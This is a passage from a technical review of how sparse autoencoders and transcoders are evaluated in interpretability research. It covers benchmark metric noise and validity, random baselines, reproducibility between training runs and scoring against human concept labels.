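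Neurons do less well in the table when fidelity and sparsity are considered together. The top ten neurons are almost as easy to describe as SAE latents, but they explain only 16 per cent of the variance, compared with 70 per cent for the SAE. The full set of neurons is the MLP itself, so its reconstruction is perfect, but it isn't limited to a few active neurons. Neither version matches a trained dictionary on sparsity, fidelity and interpretability at once. Reporting all the metrics at each number of active neurons, alongside explained variance, would show how much a trained dictionary adds.

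The results also conflict with earlier work that Paulo and colleagues cite, in which SAE latents were much easier to explain than neurons even when the comparison included only the most active neurons. Ye and colleagues found a difference of just 0.01 for the top ten neurons.

One of the researchers also inspected 50 neurons or latents of each kind without knowing their source. Similar numbers represented a concept rather than a particular word or punctuation mark: 8 for all neurons, 9 for the top ten, 9 for the SAE and 11 for the transcoder. But the annotator could not interpret 36 of the 50 neurons and 35 of the SAE latents, compared with 23 of the transcoder latents. With one annotator and such small samples, only this last difference, in the transcoder's favor, is large enough to be suggestive.

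The methods scored similarly but found mostly different parts. Ye and colleagues compared the output directions of the transcoder's 16,384 latents with those of the MLP's 9,216 neurons. Only 3.2 per cent of the latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with some neuron, and 66 per cent had none above 0.3. Latents without a matching neuron represented a concept almost as often (28 per cent of inspected cases) as those with one (32 per cent).

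Ye and colleagues raise the possibility that these latents are artifacts of the transcoder, but superposition would produce the same pattern. If a network spreads a feature over many neurons, a latent that captures it correctly will not closely match any one of them. Comparing latents with single neurons therefore can't distinguish these explanations. Distinguishing them would require checking whether the combination of neurons that best reproduces a latent also has the latent's effect on the model's output.

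## Testing the benchmark metrics themselves

A metric that no method trains on avoids one source of bias, but it can still be too noisy to distinguish between two methods, or it can measure something other than how good a decomposition is. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin tests six metrics from the SAEBench suite, which he helped build.

Four of the six metrics are automated interpretability, RAVEL, the original sparse probing test, and sae-probes, a newer version of that test that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks instead of five datasets. The other two are spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), whose scores depend on $N$, the number of latents that the test removes.

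### The smallest reliable difference

These metrics involve random choices, such as which examples to train a probe on or which latents to describe. To measure their effect, Chanin ran every metric with five random seeds on one public Gemma-2-2B SAE with about 65,000 latents. The SAE stayed the same, so all the variation came from the metrics.

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of a metric's five scores. If a researcher scores two SAEs once each, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so Chanin uses a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose 95 per cent cutoff is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96. The smallest reliable difference is then

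$$|\Delta|^*=2.78\times\sqrt{2}\,s\approx 3.93\,s$$

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, $N=50$ | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For sparse probing with one latent, the threshold is 3.93 × 0.009, or about 0.035, so a lead of 0.02 from single runs could easily be noise. For TPP, the threshold is 0.083, almost as large as the score itself. Another SAE would have to score about 0.177, nearly twice as much, before one run of each could show that it was better.

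Some published differences fall below these thresholds. When Ye and colleagues compared a transcoder with an SAE, the transcoder scored 0.008 higher on sparse probing. That difference is too small to show from single runs that the transcoder is better, whether the probe uses one, two or five latents.

Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. Chanin's formula gives about $2.3\,s$ for three runs of each SAE and $1.5\,s$ for five, although the paper states 1.6 and 1.0. For sparse probing with one latent, three runs would reduce the threshold from 0.035 to about 0.020. The noise also depends on the SAE. For TPP with $N=50$, the standard deviation was 0.025 on a smaller SAE for the same model and 0.003 on an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, so researchers should measure the noise on the SAEs they are comparing.

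Automated interpretability scores varied little between seeds, but every run used the same procedure for writing and scoring descriptions. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues) varied the procedure and found that differences in it account for most of the variance in the scores. A higher score in one paper than in another is therefore evidence of a better method only if both papers used the same procedure.

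### Scores that fall during training

Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens, two with BatchTopK and two with Matryoshka, and scored each at 28 points during training. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing and automated interpretability improved as training went on. TPP scores got worse for all four SAEs when $N$ was 50 or more, and SCR scores got worse for both BatchTopK SAEs even at the standard setting of $N=10$. A researcher who relied on TPP or SCR might therefore conclude that an SAE is better with less training.

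Such a trend can also distort comparisons between designs. With 50 active latents and $N=20$, the BatchTopK SAE's SCR score fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, while the Matryoshka SAE's rose by 0.008. Matryoshka therefore gained about 0.07 per billion tokens relative to BatchTopK, mostly because BatchTopK's score fell.

This check assumes that training an SAE longer on its own objective makes it better. Longer training could instead improve reconstruction while making the latents worse, for example by increasing feature absorption, and a good metric should then fall. A falling curve is a reason to suspect the metric, but telling whether the problem is in the metric or the SAE requires a comparison with known features.

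### Telling close variants apart

Researchers often compare small changes to one design. To reproduce this, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes the loss used at each step. He trained each variant with three seeds and split the variance of every metric into differences between variants, differences between seeds of the same variant, and fluctuations within a training run.

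Noise alone can make the variants differ a little, but in simulations with no real differences, the choice of variant explained more than 20 per cent of the variance in fewer than one in a thousand trials. In the real data, it exceeded this level for only 7 of the 34 scores: squared error, explained variance, cosine similarity between input and reconstruction, the share of latents alive, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and one of the RAVEL scores. The first three measure reconstruction, and only the last three measure how well latents capture concepts. If one variant beats a close variant on any of the other 27 scores, the result is weak evidence unless it holds over more seeds.

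For nine of the 34 scores, each of the three seeds had a different winner among the four variants. These included sparse probing with one latent, and SCR and TPP with $N=10$. Someone who trained each variant once would have reported a winner that depended on the seed. If winners were random, all three would differ with probability 3/4 × 2/4, or 37.5 per cent, which would give about 13 cases. Chanin therefore treats the nine cases as an illustration and not as separate evidence.

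A metric can pick the same variant consistently and still be invalid. TPP with $N=500$ gave the same variant the best score under all three seeds, even though this score falls during training.

The metrics also ranked the close variants differently. The average rank correlation between metrics, where +1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, was +0.44 for the four SAEs with different designs and sparsity levels but only +0.08 for the Matryoshka variants. Sparse probing with one latent and with ten latents even had a correlation of −0.4. Almost any variant will therefore come first on some metric, so researchers should choose the metric before they see the results.

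The four variants may also be about equally good. In that case no metric could rank them consistently, and the low agreement would not mean the metrics are flawed. A claim that one variant is better would still be unfounded.

### Comparing scores with known features

A metric could give consistent scores and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin tested for this on the synthetic data that he and Garriga-Alonso had built. He trained 35 SAEs, using the same five designs as before at seven L0 levels each, and wrote synthetic versions of three metrics. In the synthetic version of sparse probing, for example, the probe has to detect whether a certain feature or combination of features is present.

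He then compared each metric's ranking of the SAEs with their rankings by two measures of true quality: the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) for directions and F1 for activations. A metric passed if it tracked either one.

| Metric | Rank correlation with MCC | Rank correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 16 latents, single features | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents, combined features | +0.87 | +0.51 |
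| TPP, $N=10$ | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, $N=500$ | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, $N=500$ | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing did best, but almost every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two SAEs can therefore have nearly the same sparse probing accuracy even if one recovered the features much better.

TPP at its standard setting of $N=10$ had no relation to MCC. The relation was stronger (+0.42) when the test used rare features that the SAEs had no room to represent, although a sound metric should have shown no relation in that case.

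SCR looks acceptable at $N=10$, but Chanin also tested it on a perfect artificial SAE, built from the true directions and true activations of the 4,096 most common features. It scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On other versions of the synthetic data, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, although each figure comes from only five trained SAEs. A method can therefore score higher on SCR than another while being further from the true features.

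Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP. This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since two of their five wins on SAEBench were on those metrics. Their leads in sparse probing and RAVEL are better supported. Their fifth win was on absorption, which Chanin's audit did not cover.

Chanin ran the audit's training and variant tests on only one language model, with one seed for each of the four longer runs and three for each close variant. Automated interpretability and RAVEL require real text, so he could not check them against known features. The synthetic data may also differ from a real model's activations in ways that affect the correlations.

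Matching directions to known features is also an imperfect standard. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested whether the features that SAEs trained on toy models seemed to recover had a causal effect. Up to 77 per cent of these features had no effect in a poor SAE, and 9 per cent had none in an excellent one, including some whose directions matched almost perfectly. A higher MCC score should therefore be backed by an intervention test.

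### Random baselines

Another way to test a metric is to apply it to a decomposition that had little chance to learn. Korznikov and colleagues built three such baselines by restricting part of an SAE to random values:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions are random and never change, while the encoder trains as usual.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
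- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions are random and never change, so training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

These baselines and ordinary SAEs were trained on the same 500 million tokens with the same settings. In the paper's summary, the baselines score close to the ordinary SAEs on automated interpretability (0.87 for the baselines against 0.90), sparse probing with one latent (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing with RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72).

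The probing and editing figures come from different baselines. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

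Choosing the best of three baselines for each metric makes the baselines look stronger than any one of them is. The frozen decoder nearly matches the trained SAE on probing but does much worse on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder matches the SAE on editing but does worse on probing. The frozen decoder is also not entirely random, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions to have the same covariance as real activations.

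They repeated the comparison with JumpReLU SAEs, at a later layer and in Llama-3-8B. Trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With three seeds, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equal.

Some of the ties in editing are also uninformative. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5. At the later layer and in Llama-3-8B, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. At layer 12, where they scored 0.72, they were significantly better in 8 of 10 comparisons, and both exceptions involved soft-frozen decoders.

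The soft-frozen decoder can still change substantially during training, because its cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A latent that starts at right angles to a true feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. For comparison, two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a latent has almost no chance of reaching a given feature's exact direction, but a partial match may be enough for editing.

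They also tried a limit of 0.95, which lowers the maximum possible cosine for such a latent to about 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.691, but the editing score fell only to 0.681. This supports their view that a good editing score doesn't require accurate directions.

Chanin's audit helps explain why a frozen decoder can do well on probing. He shuffled a trained SAE's decoder so that each latent had another latent's direction. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, but the scores for both kinds of probing and automated interpretability stayed the same because these metrics use only the encoder. Improving only the decoder directions therefore cannot raise these scores, and a higher score is no evidence that the directions are right. The frozen encoder is the more demanding comparison for such metrics. It scored 0.64 on probing, and only about 30 per cent of its latents had an interpretability score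 above 0.7.

Chanin also tested a fully random SAE, with its threshold set to give the same L0 as a trained one. It scored lower than the trained SAE on all six metrics, although the gap on TPP was within the noise by his own formula. With five latents, its probing accuracy was 0.744, compared with 0.858 for the trained SAE. The useful range of this test therefore starts at about 0.74 rather than at 0.5, the accuracy of random guessing, and an SAE that scores 0.80 is about halfway between the random and trained SAEs. Researchers who claim that one method outperforms another should report both methods' positions in this range.

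In the first version of their paper, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The current version presents the results as a criticism of the metrics rather than a verdict on SAEs. This narrower conclusion fits the evidence better, because a metric that gives a random baseline a good score cannot show that a trained SAE is bad. The paper recommends training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each metric. The same test would work for transcoders, but Korznikov and colleagues have not run it.

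Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They found that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights had latents about as interpretable as those from trained models. A later version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, reports similar scores for trained and random transformers in many settings across a wide range of model sizes. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, other researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to how the descriptions were scored.

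A transformer with random weights still receives real text, so its activations reflect patterns in that text. A latent that responds to one word can be easy to describe even if the model computes nothing useful with it. If one method scores higher than another on automated interpretability, it may therefore be better at finding patterns in the text rather than the model's own mechanisms. Running both methods on a randomized copy of the model would show how much of the lead remains when there is no learned computation to find.

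### Reproducibility against a random dictionary

Benchmark scores are averages over a dictionary, so two training runs can get the same score but learn different latents. *Position* (2025) argues that agreement between runs should be an essential criterion for SAEs, and reports that suitable designs, such as TopK, can achieve high agreement.

Agreement scores also need a baseline, because some directions in a large dictionary will be similar by chance. For the earlier example of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, MMCS would be about 0.13. Liu calculates this baseline in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* from the distribution of the largest of many random cosines. In Liu's smallest network, which has 128 dimensions, it is about 0.30. An MMCS of 0.30 would be more than twice the random level in 768 dimensions but no better than random in Liu's network. When two methods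 have vectors with different numbers of dimensions or dictionaries of different sizes, researchers should compare each score with its own baseline.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every measure of agreement with a random baseline. After limited training on stored activations, reconstruction seemed to have converged, but agreement between decoder directions was still within 1.5 per cent of the baseline. Longer training increased this agreement, but agreement on when latents activate and what they do improved more slowly. The paper recommends reporting reconstruction, agreement relative to the baseline, agreement of activations on new data, and either a ground-truth test or a practical one.

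Liu followed the same process in a small transformer trained on arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Agreement between TopK SAEs kept rising for over a thousand epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level. In Pythia-410M, dictionaries of very different sizes all reached agreement of 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level after enough training, although size had seemed to matter earlier. A method that is more consistent than another after a short run may only be learning faster.

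Liu also found that a comparison at epoch 10 would have favoured the wrong training procedure. Restarting latents that had stopped activating raised agreement to 0.888 at that point, but agreement later fell below that of SAEs trained without restarts.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of latents strictly matched one in the reference SAE after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million. Yet reconstruction and sparse probing scores were already close to the reference at 5 million, and the smaller runs sometimes scored better on absorption and automated interpretability. A better benchmark score therefore does not indicate which individual latents to trust.

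Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a random share of the data will converge to the same latents as one trained on all of it. They assume that training finds the best solution and that the objective has only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents. Low agreement between runs may therefore come from too little data, incomplete training or an objective that several dictionaries satisfy equally well.

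*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) measures agreement for each latent separately. It trains several SAEs with different seeds and counts how many contain a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to a given latent. If six out of eight do, the estimated chance that the latent reappears is 75 per cent. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary of this work, latents that rarely reappear contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and they lie in small subspaces that do recur. Different runs may find the same plane but describe it with different pairs of directions, as SPD could with the identity matrix in the toy networks. This alone should not count against a method, so researchers should also compare the subspaces.

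High agreement alone does not show that a method is better. A network's own neurons are identical every time one examines them, and so are frozen random directions generated from the same seed.

### Concepts that people have labelled

Human labels offer a standard that does not depend on any method's training objective. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) used them to test SAEs trained on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. The images were bird photographs with labels such as "striped belly" and everyday scenes with labelled objects.

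For each label, the procedure selects up to three latents that activate on the images with that label and scores the match with F1. A concept counts as detected if any of its selected latents is active. After choosing the first latent, the procedure looks for one that covers the images the first missed, and it stops when another latent would not improve the score.

A latent might match a label only because it responds to something that often appears with the labeled feature, such as a background. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. For example, a bird's breast changes from plain to spotted, or an umbrella disappears from a street scene. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand.

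Let $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ be the average change in detection of the concept that was added, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ the average change for the one that was removed. Their score is

$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Suppose the latents for "spotted" switch on in 40 per cent of the pairs, the latents for "plain" switch off in 30 per cent, and neither ever changes in the wrong direction. The score is then 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. For the street scenes, where objects are only removed, the first term is zero.

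Klotz and colleagues applied their scores and three existing metrics to trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. One existing metric, which measures how well an SAE preserves the neighbourhoods between images, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Another, which measures whether a latent activates on similar images, hardly changed. The third failed on the bird images but not on the everyday scenes. Their own matching score dropped clearly without training, and their TAPAScore fell almost to zero. If a metric cannot distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one, a higher score on it is poor evidence that one method is better than another. However, Klotz and colleagues chose these checks for their own metrics, so an independent test would be more convincing.

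An SAE can win on the matching score just because its dictionary is larger. Even an untrained SAE scores higher with more latents, because it has more chances of a lucky match. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. This correction was not always enough. For TopK SAEs on the bird images, the corrected matching score rose up to 2,048 latents, while TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Comparing a large dictionary with a small one could therefore give opposite results on the two scores. On the everyday scenes, the two scores were almost uncorrelated when several latents could match a label, and negatively correlated when only one could.

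All the SAEs scored well below supervised probes, which means that much of the labelled information in the image models did not appear as separate latents. The results also depend on the quality and detail of the labels, and an SAE gets no credit for correct distinctions that the labels leave out.
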